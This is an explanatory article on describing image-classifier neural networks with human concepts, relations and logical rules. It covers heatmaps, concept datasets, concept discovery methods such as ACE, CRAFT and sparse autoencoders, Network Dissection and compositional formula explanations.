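# Describing neural networks with human concepts, their relations and rules

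## Concepts, relations and rules as descriptions of a network

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "teapot" or "vase", usually with a score for every label on its list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose constants (the weights) come from training on labelled examples. They work well, but they contain millions of weights, and reading those numbers does not explain why a network labelled a given picture "teapot".

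One way to describe an image network is to use the words a person would use for the same pictures. For example, a teapot has a handle and a spout on opposite sides of its body. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) dates the current research to 2017 and 2018, when three groups published methods for linking named concepts to the internal parts of image networks. The other half of the work, learning logical rules from examples, is decades older.

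### From pixels to activations

A picture enters the network as a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), the most common design for images, these values pass through a stack of layers, which Rabold (2024), in *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains*, describes stage by stage. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. For filter k and input x, the result at position [a, b] is

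```
o[a, b] = Σ k[r, s, t] · x[a + r, b + s, t]
```

where the sum runs over the filter's rows r, columns s and channels t (for the first layer, the three colours).

A 2 × 2 filter can have −1 in both left cells and 1 in both right cells. On a grey picture where black is 0 and white is 1, its weighted sum of the pixels is 2 over a patch that is black on the left and white on the right, 0 over plain white, and −2 over a patch that is white on the left and black on the right. Most networks then replace negative results with zero, so the output is positive where the picture gets brighter from left to right and zero elsewhere.

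An activation is the number a filter outputs at one position in the image. A filter's activations, arranged by position, form its activation map, and the filter together with its map is called a unit. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) represents a layer's output as a cube, with two axes for the position in the image and the third for the filter. A line through the cube at one position is a vector with one number per filter.

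More convolutional layers process these maps in the same way. Pooling layers between them shrink the maps by keeping only the largest number in each block. Filters in early layers respond to edges and blobs of colour, later ones to shapes and textures, and the last ones to whole objects. The network then unrolls the last maps into one row of numbers and passes it through fully connected layers, which produce the scores.

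Each activation depends on a limited region of the picture, its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width from each layer's filter width k and stride s (the distance the filter moves between positions).

```
width = 1 + Σ (k − 1) · (product of the strides of all earlier layers)
```

Two layers with filters 3 wide and stride 1 give a receptive field 5 pixels wide. A pooling step of width 2 and stride 2 widens it to 6, and another layer with filters 3 wide widens it to 10, because neighbouring positions in the map are now two pixels apart. In VGG-16, a CNN from 2014, the field is 212 pixels wide by the last map. In ResNet-50 it is 483, which is wider than many input images. Pixels near the centre of the field have more routes to the activation and so affect it more. A high value in a late map therefore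 gives a rough location and also reflects much of the surroundings.

In an image classifier, the numbers in the first layer are colours and those in the last are scores for labels, because people set them up that way. Nobody assigned meanings to the numbers in the layers between, and training only adjusted the weights until the errors fell. A researcher can guess a name for a unit from the pictures that activate it most strongly. This sometimes works, but the name loses detail. For example, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports several units for floppy ears in one network, which differ in how droopy and how long the ears are and in what surrounds them.

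Sometimes no single human concept describes a unit. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* mentions a unit in a vision model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, so a high activation alone does not show which of them is in the picture. Such units are called polysemantic. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that a network may work with coherent units of information for which people have no word. A vocabulary of human concepts can miss those units entirely.

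### What a heatmap leaves out

The usual way to explain an image classifier's decision is a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that contributed most to the label but doesn't name what they show. LIME, one popular method, divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, blanks out random selections of them, runs the classifier on every altered copy and fits a linear model that gives each patch a weight. Grad-CAM instead uses the network's internal activations. It computes how strongly the label's score depends on each activation map of a chosen layer, adds the maps up with those strengths as weights, and stretches the positive part over the picture. Heatmaps can expose real faults in a classifier. LIME's inventors deliberately trained one on wolf photographs that all contained snow and husky photographs that did not, and it learned to use snow as the sign of a wolf. A heatmap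 reveals this by colouring the snow.

Highlighting parts of a picture cannot fully explain a decision that depends on more than which things are in it. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid, 2021) lists five kinds of information that highlighting cannot convey, including feature values, quantification, negation and recursion. Colouring an eye does not show whether the lids are tightened, which indicates pain, or wide open, which indicates startle. If an inspector passes a wheel rim because *all* the blowholes in its supporting parts are smaller than 0.5 mm, marking the blowholes conveys neither the "all" nor the limit. Negation is harder still, because a missing object has no pixels to colour. When a person is classified as not a terrorist because he or she holds no weapon, the highlight lands on the flower in the person's hand.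 Highlighting also cannot express a recursive rule, such as that each stone in a stone circle is larger than the last, for any number of stones.

Relations can distinguish a tower from a bungalow. Both have windows, and the only difference that matters in this example is that the tower's windows are above each other while the bungalow's are side by side. A heatmap for either building colours the windows.

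The reader can see in the photograph how the windows are arranged, but cannot tell whether the arrangement mattered to the classifier. The same coloured windows would be consistent with a classifier that counts windows, one that responds to their shape, and one that needs them in a vertical row. In a simpler example from *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (Rabold, Deininger and colleagues, 2019), a green block and a blue block are both highlighted, and the explanation could be that both are present or that the green one is on the blue one.

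Heatmaps leave out how parts are arranged, which matters because ordinary CNNs can classify images by arrangement. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid showed this with the Picasso dataset, a set of artificial collages in which every face has two eyes, a nose and a mouth, either in their normal places or shuffled. Both classes contain the same parts, so a classifier can't distinguish them by checking which parts are present. The three CNNs they fine-tuned on the task all scored above 99% on 1,998 test pictures.

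Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, consider heatmaps expressive enough when the presence of simple features decides the label. But each heatmap explains only one picture, and as Schwalbe points out, heatmaps give no insight into how the network encodes anything internally.

### What a description contains

The nouns and adjectives in a description of a network name concepts. A concept can be an object, a part, a material, a texture, a colour or a property of the whole scene, such as "rainy", as long as people can name it and recognise it in the input.

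A relation links two concepts or two parts. It can be spatial, as in top_of(A, B), or hierarchical, as in is_a(cat, animal). Which relations are worth stating depends on what the object is being compared with. For example, vertical rows of windows distinguish a tower from a bungalow but not from another tower. A relation may also hold for only some members of a class. Finzel and colleagues explain that one picture shows a teapot and not a vase because the spout is to the right of the handle, and they note that this holds only for teapots that face right.

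A rule combines such statements into a condition for a label. The simplest kind, a propositional rule, mentions only what is present or absent. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, quote one about pictures of trains:

```
LongFreightTrain ← LongTrain ∧ FreightTrain
```

The rule "There is a long freight train if there is a long train and there is a freight train" works for pictures with one train. In a picture with a long passenger train and a short freight train, both conditions hold but the conclusion is false, because the rule cannot require the same train to be both long and a freight train.

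Propositional rules can still describe a good deal. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyFOLD, a system that converts the last convolutional layer's outputs on the training images into a table of ones and zeros, then learns rules with exceptions from that table. Each condition in a rule refers to an active filter, and a labelling step then names the filters. According to the review, people understand such a rule set far less well as the number of conditions grows.

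A first-order rule has variables, which stand for particular parts of the picture. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid obtained this one for a VGG-16 network trained on the Picasso faces, using inductive logic programming, a method that learns rules from positive and negative examples:

```
face(F) :- contains(F, A), isa(A, nose),
           contains(F, B), isa(B, mouth),
           top_of(A, B),
           contains(F, C), top_of(C, A).
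```

Capital letters are variables, ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". The rule therefore means "F is a face if it contains a nose and a mouth, the nose is above the mouth, and F contains something else above the nose." The letter A refers to the same nose throughout, which removes the difficulty with the trains. The "something else" needs no name because every Picasso picture has two eyes, one nose and one mouth, so if the mouth is below the nose, anything above the nose must be an eye.

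### Present, used, reproduced

The claim that a network "has the concept of a nose" could mean that its activations contain information about noses, that the classifier uses this information, or that a rule about noses reproduces the classifier's outputs. People often treat these as the same claim, but evidence for one can be very weak evidence for another.

Probing tests whether a layer's activations contain information about a concept, such as a nose. A researcher records the activations for many pictures and trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict from them whether a nose is in the picture. If the probe succeeds on new pictures, the information is there. Lee and colleagues repeat the standard objection that, because the probe is trained independently of the network, it may use features that the network does not rely on.

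To study whether a network uses a concept, researchers can use concept activation methods. These find a direction in a layer's activations that represents the concept, then estimate whether a small change along it would raise or lower a label's score. They come closer to measuring use than probes do. But Barez and colleagues argue that concept vectors do not in general provide causal evidence by themselves, and that researchers should also intervene by changing the activations, running the rest of the network and observing the output.

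Experiments can measure the gap between the information present in a network and the information it uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in simple pictures. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and keeps one vector per patch, plus a summary vector for the final answer. They probed the vectors for the count. They also ran the network on pairs of pictures, such as one with two objects and one with a single object, and copied vectors from one run into the other.

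In the final layers, probes read the count from the object vectors with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those vectors changed nothing. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but copying the vector of an object that appeared in both pictures switched the answer from 1 to 2. The summary vector held the count from the middle layers on but affected the answer only in the last layers. This is one small network on a toy task, though the pattern held across 20 pairs of pictures. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites a similar earlier result. When researchers removed the information a probe had found, the probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the network's task depended on that information.

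Rule extraction addresses the third claim. The rules act as a surrogate, a readable model meant to give the same outputs as the network, and fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two agree. The face rule above agreed with VGG-16 on 99.60% of the test pictures, and similar rules reached 99.05% for AlexNet and 99.75% for ResNeXt. These figures are weaker evidence about the inside of the network than they look, because the networks themselves were right more than 99% of the time. A rule written from the definition of a correctly arranged face, without examining the network, would have matched it about as well. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that two models can behave identically while computing their outputs in radically different ways.

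Fidelity also depends on the test pictures. The Picasso faces have four fixed places for the features, and the rule picks out the correct arrangement within that layout. If the second eye is moved to the chin, the rule still accepts the picture as a face. The 99.60% fidelity does not show how VGG-16 would classify that picture.

### The order of the work

Researchers first choose the concepts, because later steps can use only those on the list. They locate each concept in the activations, either in a single unit or as a direction across many, and then test whether the classifier uses it, because it may not use a concept that is easy to find. They compute spatial relations from the positions of the located concepts, and separately work out which concepts fall under broader ones. The concepts and relations then become the facts from which a learning program builds rules. Errors in early steps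 affect later ones. For example, a detector that misplaces noses produces false top_of facts, and the program learns from them as readily as from true ones. Finally, researchers check the rules against the network on pictures that were not used to learn them.

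## Choosing and defining the concepts

A program can search a network for the concept "wheel" only if somebody supplies data that represent the concept, such as photographs with every wheel outlined. These data are the operational definition of the concept, so for the rest of the analysis a wheel is whatever the outlines cover. If the annotators outlined tyres but left out hubs, a unit that responds only to hubs will seem unrelated to wheels.

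Schwalbe lists the label formats in use, which include a yes or no for the whole picture, a mask, a box or a position, and a number for properties that come in degrees. The formats differ a good deal in how much work they take and how much they leave unspecified.

### Masks and the Broden data set

A concept mask is the most exact of these definitions, but it usually takes the most work because someone has to outline every instance in every picture. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) avoided most of that work by merging five existing collections into one, called Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset). They wanted to compare single units with as many concepts as possible. Broden separates its concepts into six categories.

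| Category | Concepts | Average number of pictures per concept | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | the whole picture |
| Object | 584 | 491 | marked pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | marked pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | marked pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | the whole picture |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | every pixel, labelled by a program |

The rows add up to 1,376, but the paper counts 1,197 concepts in total and does not explain the difference.

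Every concept in Broden is an English word. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, removed 29 words that were too general (such as "machine" for a car) and kept only labels with at least ten pictures. A pixel can have labels from several categories. For example, a black pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in one of the original collections has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden.

The merging removes the words "left" and "front", so a program that needs them must work them out from the positions of the masks. That can be hard, because a mask marks an area without separating the individuals in it. If two cats stand close together, their legs may form a single patch of "leg".

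Masks suit parts and objects because these have edges, whereas a scene such as a kitchen fills the whole photograph. Textures are a less obvious case, because the stripes on a shirt do end somewhere. Broden takes its textures from the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD), which Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Describing Textures in the Wild*. They chose pictures that show almost nothing but the texture, so that they could study how people describe textures without also having to find where each texture begins and ends.

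This limits which relations a researcher can state later. The fact top_of(A, B) needs positions for both A and B, which masks of a nose and a mouth would provide. A label for the whole picture gives no position, so "kitchen" can appear in a rule only as a condition on the entire picture. A stripe detector trained on DTD may well produce a map with high values over a zebra, and a program could read a position from that map, but Broden contains no outlined stripes to check it against.

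### Example pictures, attributes, text and expert vocabularies

Defining a concept with example pictures takes much less work. The method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), called *concept activation vectors*, needs one set of pictures that show the concept and another set that do not, such as photographs of striped objects and random photographs. Ten to twenty examples of the concept can be enough. Researchers can define any concept they can collect pictures of, including a rainy street or an old-fashioned room.

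The positive pictures usually share more than the concept. If most of the striped objects are zebras, grass and four legs separate the positive pictures from the negative ones about as well as stripes do. A better negative set would contain horses in grass. Lee and colleagues mention a variant that uses only the positive pictures, because the result otherwise depends on which random photographs the researcher picked as negatives.

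Attribute labels take more work to collect, because somebody has to answer a list of questions about every picture. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes the standard example, known as CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Online workers labelled each photograph with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 choices. They also clicked on the positions of 15 body parts. Animals with Attributes 2, another common choice, has 85 attributes and 37,322 pictures of 50 kinds of animal, according to *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

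Each CUB photograph had its attributes judged by only one worker, who was not a bird expert. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) gives the example of a belly that some workers call red and others rufous (reddish-brown). That paper trained networks that first predict a list of concepts and then compute the label from them. It needed cleaner data, so it took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, all crows get that label. It then dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had, which left 112.

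The vote removes disagreements between workers, but it also changes what the labels mean. "Has black wings" now means "belongs to a species whose wings the workers mostly called black", and it applies even to a crow whose wings are out of sight. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the species labels agree with the original ones on only about 82% of picture-attribute pairs. Counting only the workers' most confident answers raised this to just 84%, so careless guesses are not the main reason for the disagreement. The labels differ partly because some attributes are hidden in a given photograph and some vary between males and females of one species.

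The same study shows why this matters for relations. Saralajew and colleagues trained a model that computes each attribute's score from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, which let them trace every score back to a place in the picture. They counted a place as correct if its distance from the point workers had clicked was at most 15% of the diagonal of the box around the bird. The table gives the share of correct places.

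| Training labels | Head attributes | Body attributes |
|---|---|---|
| One set per species | 80% | 18% |
| One set per photograph | 59% | 46% |

When attributes are labeled by species, all pictures of a species have the same labels, and the head is a very good sign of the species. The model could therefore predict body, wing and tail attributes by looking at the head, and mostly did. A program that computed spatial relations from where the model looked would put the wings on the head. Labeling each photograph separately helped, but the model still located only 8% of the tail attributes and 4% of the leg attributes correctly.

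Researchers can define a concept with a text prompt instead of labelling examples. CLIP is a model that turns both pictures and texts into vectors in the same space, so that a picture of a zebra lies close to the word "zebra". A researcher can type "striped" and rank pictures by how close their vectors are to the word's. Lee and colleagues describe a method that does this with the 20,000 most common English words. Prompts can express almost anything, including phrases that no data set has labels for. But the concept is then defined by whatever CLIP learned to associate with the prompt, including its mistakes.

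A longer prompt does not always help. *Instruction Distillation* (2026) contains two descriptions of the DTD texture "banded". One is parallel lines "with varying widths and spacing" and the other is "horizontal stripes of equal width", so vertical stripes of uneven width fit only the first.

Finally, a researcher can take concepts from an expert vocabulary or an ontology. WordNet, which groups English words by meaning, and ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, are general examples. A field such as medicine may have its own. An existing one takes little work to use, and its entries come with relations such as is_a(sparrow, bird) that a rule learner can use directly. But the entries don't come with pictures, so someone still has to connect each one to pixels with masks, examples, labels or prompts, and this step can lose precision. For example, CUB's attributes come from an online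 tool for identifying birds. "Rufous" may be a precise word to birdwatchers, but its meaning in CUB depends on workers, most of whom are not birdwatchers.

### Three definitions of "striped"

DTD has 47 texture words, with separate entries for "striped", "banded" and "zigzagged". Cimpoi and colleagues call the texture attributes subjective. Each word is the key word for 120 pictures, which workers voted on using a dictionary definition. A picture can get further words if about three out of five workers agree. To save money, Cimpoi and colleagues mostly asked about words that often occur with the key word and assumed that the others did not apply.

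A second definition is a set of photographs of striped objects, contrasted with random photographs. A third is the CUB attribute "breast pattern: striped", after the majority vote. Here is how five imaginary pictures would be classified under each definition.

| Picture | DTD texture label | Photographs of striped objects | CUB species attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped cloth that fills the frame | striped | striped | no label |
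| Zebra in tall grass | left out, because the texture does not fill the picture | striped | no label |
| Zigzag wallpaper | "zigzagged", and "striped" only if workers add it | depends on the collector | no label |
| Sparrow seen from behind, from a species with mostly striped breasts | left out | not striped, if its back is plain | striped |
| Bird with a striped breast, from a species with mostly plain breasts | left out | striped | not striped |

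Two researchers who define "striped" with different pictures could test the same network for it and get opposite answers, both correct. For example, a network that responds to stripes only on animals might do badly on pictures of cloth and wallpaper but well on photographs of objects. A claim that a network represents stripes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which pictures the researchers used to define the concept.

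### Concepts discovered without labels

All these definitions begin with a list that a person wrote. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, object that the list of possible concepts has no end and that people may fail to think of the right ones. Their method, ACE, instead looks for groups of similar picture fragments:

1. Take 50 pictures of one class and cut each into 15, 50 and 80 segments of similar pixels. Large segments tend to show objects and small ones textures. This gives 7,250 segments.
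2. Resize every segment to the network's input size, fill the space around it with grey, and record its activations in a late layer.
3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters, so that segments with similar activations end up together.
4. Keep the 40 segments closest to the centre of each cluster. Discard clusters that come from very few pictures or have very few members.
5. Rank the remaining clusters by how much they matter for the class.

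Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For "basketball", the most important cluster showed the players' jerseys, not the ball. They looked at 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48. A person listing concepts for "basketball" could easily have left jerseys out.

ACE sometimes produces several clusters for the same thing, such as wavy, calm and shiny sea. The ACE paper leaves open whether the network treats these differently or whether they should be one concept. Because ACE handles each class separately, duplicates also appear across classes. *ConceptExplainer* (2022) mentions snowy backgrounds found once for huskies and once for wolves, and uses a second round of clustering to group such concepts.

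Another weakness is that every segment belongs to exactly one cluster, even if it shows both a wheel and a road. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, let a fragment contain several concepts in different amounts:

1. Collect the pictures that the network assigns to a class, including the ones it gets wrong.
2. Cut crops out of them and enlarge these to the input size. No grey filling is necessary.
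3. Record the activations of a layer and average each unit's map, so that every crop becomes a row of p numbers. The n rows form a table A.
4. Choose a number of concepts r and find two smaller tables, U and W, whose product comes as close as possible to A.

```
minimise  ½ ‖A − U Wᵀ‖²   with no negative numbers in U or W
```

Each of the r columns of W is a concept vector, and each row of U gives the amounts of the concepts in one crop. Suppose a layer has three units and CRAFT finds the concept vectors (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). A crop with activations (4, 3, 3) then contains two parts of the first concept and one part of the second. This procedure, called non-negative matrix factorisation, can only add concepts, not subtract them, which makes the result easier to read. For the class "chain saw", CRAFT found concepts that look like the engine, the blade, a person's head, plants, jeans and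 a tree trunk.

If a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeats the factorisation in an earlier layer, where the network may still represent its components separately. Different pairs of tables can fit A about equally well, so the solution may not be unique, although Fel and colleagues saw little variation between runs.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also represents activations as sums of concept vectors, but it usually learns thousands of them from all kinds of inputs at once. It is a small neural network with two stages. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a long list of feature values f₁, f₂ and so on, replacing negative results with zero. The decoder multiplies each value by that feature's direction d and adds the results to rebuild x.

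```
rebuilt x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
loss      = ‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + …)
```

Here b is a constant vector. Training adjusts both stages to make the loss small over many recorded activations. The first term of the loss increases with the error in the rebuilt vector. The second increases with the size of the feature values, so training pushes most of them to zero and leaves only a few active for each input. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The directions must keep a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the second term by making the values tiny and the directions long.

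An SAE can help with polysemantic units, such as the one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The two rarely appear together, so giving each its own feature leads to a lower loss. But the result depends on the sparsity weight λ and the dictionary size, and the loss has no term that favors features people can name.

### How well the names hold

None of these procedures produces words, so a person usually looks at the segments, crops or inputs with the highest values and writes down what they have in common. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this with 30 people. When shown six images, one of which came from a different concept, the participants found the odd one out 99% of the time, against 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. Naming the concepts was harder. On average, 56% of the participants chose the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people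 wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", although they had all seen the same images. The choice of name changes the meaning of any rule that uses the concept.

Fel and colleagues ran a similar test with five crops, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Machine learning experts found the odd one out in 70% of cases and other people in 61%. After CRAFT split the concepts into smaller ones, these rates rose to 75% and 67%, although the experts' improvement could be due to chance. Tests like these show that people see a pattern in a cluster, but not that a particular name for it is right.

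The name given to a concept can greatly change the explanation. In one CRAFT example, a ResNet50 labels a picture of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". Fel and colleagues call the two concepts that contributed most "dirt" and "ski pants", since people often wear ski pants when they shovel snow. These names suggest that the network mistook a spacesuit for ski pants. If the second concept were called "thick, padded trousers", we would instead say that the network recognised the clothing correctly and was wrong only to infer a shovel from it. The image crops that illustrate the concept could fit either name. Fel and colleagues admit that some concepts are hard to label and that this invites confirmation bias.

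Automatic naming avoids some of the subjectivity but has other problems. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) names each cluster after its best match in a bank of labelled concepts. A match is scored by the probability that a picture with the labelled concept gets a higher value than a picture without it. Clustering and an SAE did about equally well by this measure. But every cluster gets a name, even if its best match is poor, and several clusters can get the same name. The method also cannot produce a name that isn't in the bank.

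*Discover-then-Name* (2024) checks names more loosely. It grouped photographs of scenes by the strengths of their discovered concepts. For instance, concepts and pictures related to farming ended up together. This suggests that the names are roughly right, but a tractor feature misnamed "barn" would also pass this check.

The name people give a unit can differ from the concept whose masks it matches best. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports a unit that people called "windows" but that best matched the texture "chequered" in Broden. Many windows look chequered, so both names describe the pictures, but only "chequered" implies that the unit would also respond to a chessboard.

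### Labelled or discovered concepts

Labelled concepts are useful because anyone can look up what they mean. Two researchers can test different networks for the same concept, and the labels can be used in rules and ontologies without further work. A factory that wants to know whether its classifier responds to blowholes in wheel rims should label blowholes. The disadvantage is that the network may rely on something nobody labelled.

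However, a detector trained on clear labels may not detect what those labels describe. Saralajew and colleagues also tested a concept embedding model, which predicts CUB's attributes and stores an additional vector for each. They blurred the body part that an attribute describes, such as a wing or belly, and measured the change in the attribute's score, which runs from 0 to 1. The score fell by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area, so it hardly depended on the body part.

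Discovered concepts come from the network's own activations, which is why ACE could find the jerseys. They are the better choice for somebody looking for surprises. However, a pattern in the activations may not affect the network's label. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) make this criticism of labelled concepts and of concepts found by statistics alone. They search instead for groups of directions that contribute strongly to the output. For the "basketball" score of a VGG-16, they found four such groups, which people then had to name as the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

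The two approaches work well in sequence. After ACE has found a cluster that looks like jerseys, a researcher can outline jerseys in new photographs and test the network for them as for any other labelled concept. This requires some annotation, but only for a concept that there is already some reason to look for in the network. It also tests whether the name is right, because if the cluster actually represents bright numbers on cloth, jerseys without numbers should fail to activate it.

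## Describing single units by concepts and their logical combinations

Once concepts have masks, a program can compare those masks with each unit in a network. Network Dissection treats each unit as a detector that outlines one concept, and measures how closely the outline matches the concept's mask. This takes no training, only one run of the network over the labelled pictures.

### Network Dissection

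Bau and colleagues apply the following steps to each unit, using the pictures in Broden:

1. Run the network on every picture and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting all positions in all pictures.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the concept masks, using interpolation to fill in the values between neighbouring positions.
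4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These pixels form the unit's mask.
5. Compute the IoU between the unit's mask and the mask of every concept.
6. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided it is above 0.04.

```
IoU = pixels in both masks / pixels in at least one of the masks
```

Both counts are totals over all pictures with at least one label in the concept's category. Suppose the data set has 100,000 pixels, so the unit's mask covers 500 of them.

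| Concept | Pixels it covers | Shared with the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 800 | 200 | 200 / 1,100 = 0.18 |
| grass | 4,000 | 300 | 300 / 4,200 = 0.07 |
| ear | 120 | 60 | 60 / 560 = 0.11 |

The unit gets the name "dog". It overlaps more with grass, but most of the grass lies outside its mask.

The fixed threshold limits the scores that large concepts can reach. If a unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and the sky covers 20%, their IoU cannot exceed 0.025. Even a unit that responded only to sky would stay below the cut-off.

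A unit with a low IoU can also be a useful detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They marked the top 1% of activations and took the concept masks from a segmentation model, which labels pixels, instead of from people. Unit 150 matched "airplane" with an IoU of only 0.09, yet a threshold on its highest activation separated airliners and warplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The network was trained without airplane labels. It presumably learned to detect airplanes because they help it recognise airfields and hangars.

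In their 2017 study, Bau and colleagues checked the names by showing people the highlighted parts of 15 pictures per unit and asking whether a name described most of them. For the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet, people accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of names that other people had written. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Broden's colours and textures are often too crude to describe what units in early layers respond to.

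### Formulas instead of single names

The best single name for a unit can still describe it poorly. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. Network Dissection named unit 106 in this layer "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, although the unit responds to sports grounds in general, except football fields. Single names also made different units look the same, with 15 of the layer's 512 units named "pool table".

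Mu and Andreas therefore describe units with formulas that combine concepts using AND, OR and NOT. A program computes each formula's mask pixel by pixel, then scores it by IoU like any other mask. One of their units responds to water that is not blue. The following example uses invented numbers and a unit mask of 100 pixels to show how a longer formula could raise the score of such a unit.

| Formula | Pixels it covers | Shared with the unit | IoU |
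|---|---|---|---|
| water | 120 | 60 | 60 / 160 = 0.38 |
| water OR river | 170 | 90 | 90 / 180 = 0.50 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 110 | 85 | 85 / 125 = 0.68 |

Adding "river" brings in 30 more of the unit's pixels, along with 20 that don't belong to it. Excluding blue then removes 60 pixels, only 5 of which belong to the unit.

With 1,198 concepts, there are about 15 billion three-concept formulas, far too many to try them all, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. It starts with the best single concepts, extends each with every other concept, keeps the ten highest-scoring formulas and repeats. With up to ten concepts per formula, the average IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099. For unit 106, it rose to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. Its ten-concept formula includes bullrings, pitches, tennis courts and several other grounds, and excludes football fields and railings.

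A higher IoU does not show that the concepts in a formula belong together. A little algebra shows when adding a concept with OR raises the score:

```
new pixels inside the unit's mask / new pixels outside it > current IoU
```

At an IoU of 0.059, adding a concept with OR raises the score if it adds about one pixel inside the mask for every 17 outside. This bar is so low that a concept can pass it even if it is unrelated to the others. For a unit that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, "cat OR car" would score better than "cat", just as "water OR river" scores better than "water". The scores don't distinguish the first formula, which lists two unrelated things, from the second, which describes roughly one.

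Mu and Andreas had to judge by eye whether the concepts in each unit's description were meaningfully related. They inspected 128 units and found that 69% responded to a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Some units were coherent even though their descriptions looked odd. For example, the unit described as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. Of the 88 meaningful units, 28 were of this kind.

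The formulas also helped to predict the network's mistakes. The unit for non-blue water contributed strongly to the label "swimming hole", and colouring the water blue changed the label to "grotto" in this network and several others. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the label to "clean room", but only in the network that the formulas described.

A formula that fits a unit well can go with lower accuracy. Mu and Andreas applied the method to a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or neither. One unit responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and pushed the answer towards "contradiction", which is a crude shortcut. In this network, the better a formula matched a unit, the less accurate the network was on inputs that activated the unit (a correlation of −0.60). In the image network, the correlation was positive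 but weaker (0.31).

### The rest of a unit's activations

For image networks, the descriptions so far cover only the highest 0.5% or 1% of a unit's activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides all of a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and finds a formula of up to three concepts for each. To save time, it uses the sizes and outer boundaries of a formula's concept masks to estimate the best IoU the formula could reach, and computes the exact IoU only where the estimate is high enough. This cut the number of exact computations per unit from about 40,000 to 129, and the time from about an hour to less than two minutes.

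In the lowest activation range, 93% of the sampled ResNet-18 units had formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey". Untrained networks produced the same kind of formula, so the search probably returns these when there is nothing to find. The formulas for the lowest range nevertheless had the highest IoU, averaging 0.27 against 0.09 in the top range. Low activations and common colours both cover large areas, so they overlap easily. The higher IoU therefore doesn't mean that low activations are the best understood.

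Higher activation ranges were more informative. As its activation rose, unit 455 responded to streets in increasingly specific settings, while unit 368 responded to a series of unrelated things, including windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of units responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their full range. They call this judgement subjective. Their test is also stricter than Mu and Andreas's, because a unit passes only if the formulas for all five ranges are related.

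### How often beam search misses the best formula

Beam search can miss the best formula, because a concept that scores poorly alone may be part of a high-scoring combination. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026; first posted in November 2025) gives an algorithm that always finds the best formula up to a chosen length. For every partial formula, it computes an upper limit on the IoU that any extension could reach. If this limit is below a score that another formula is guaranteed to reach, the algorithm discards the partial formula and all its extensions, since none of them can be the best.

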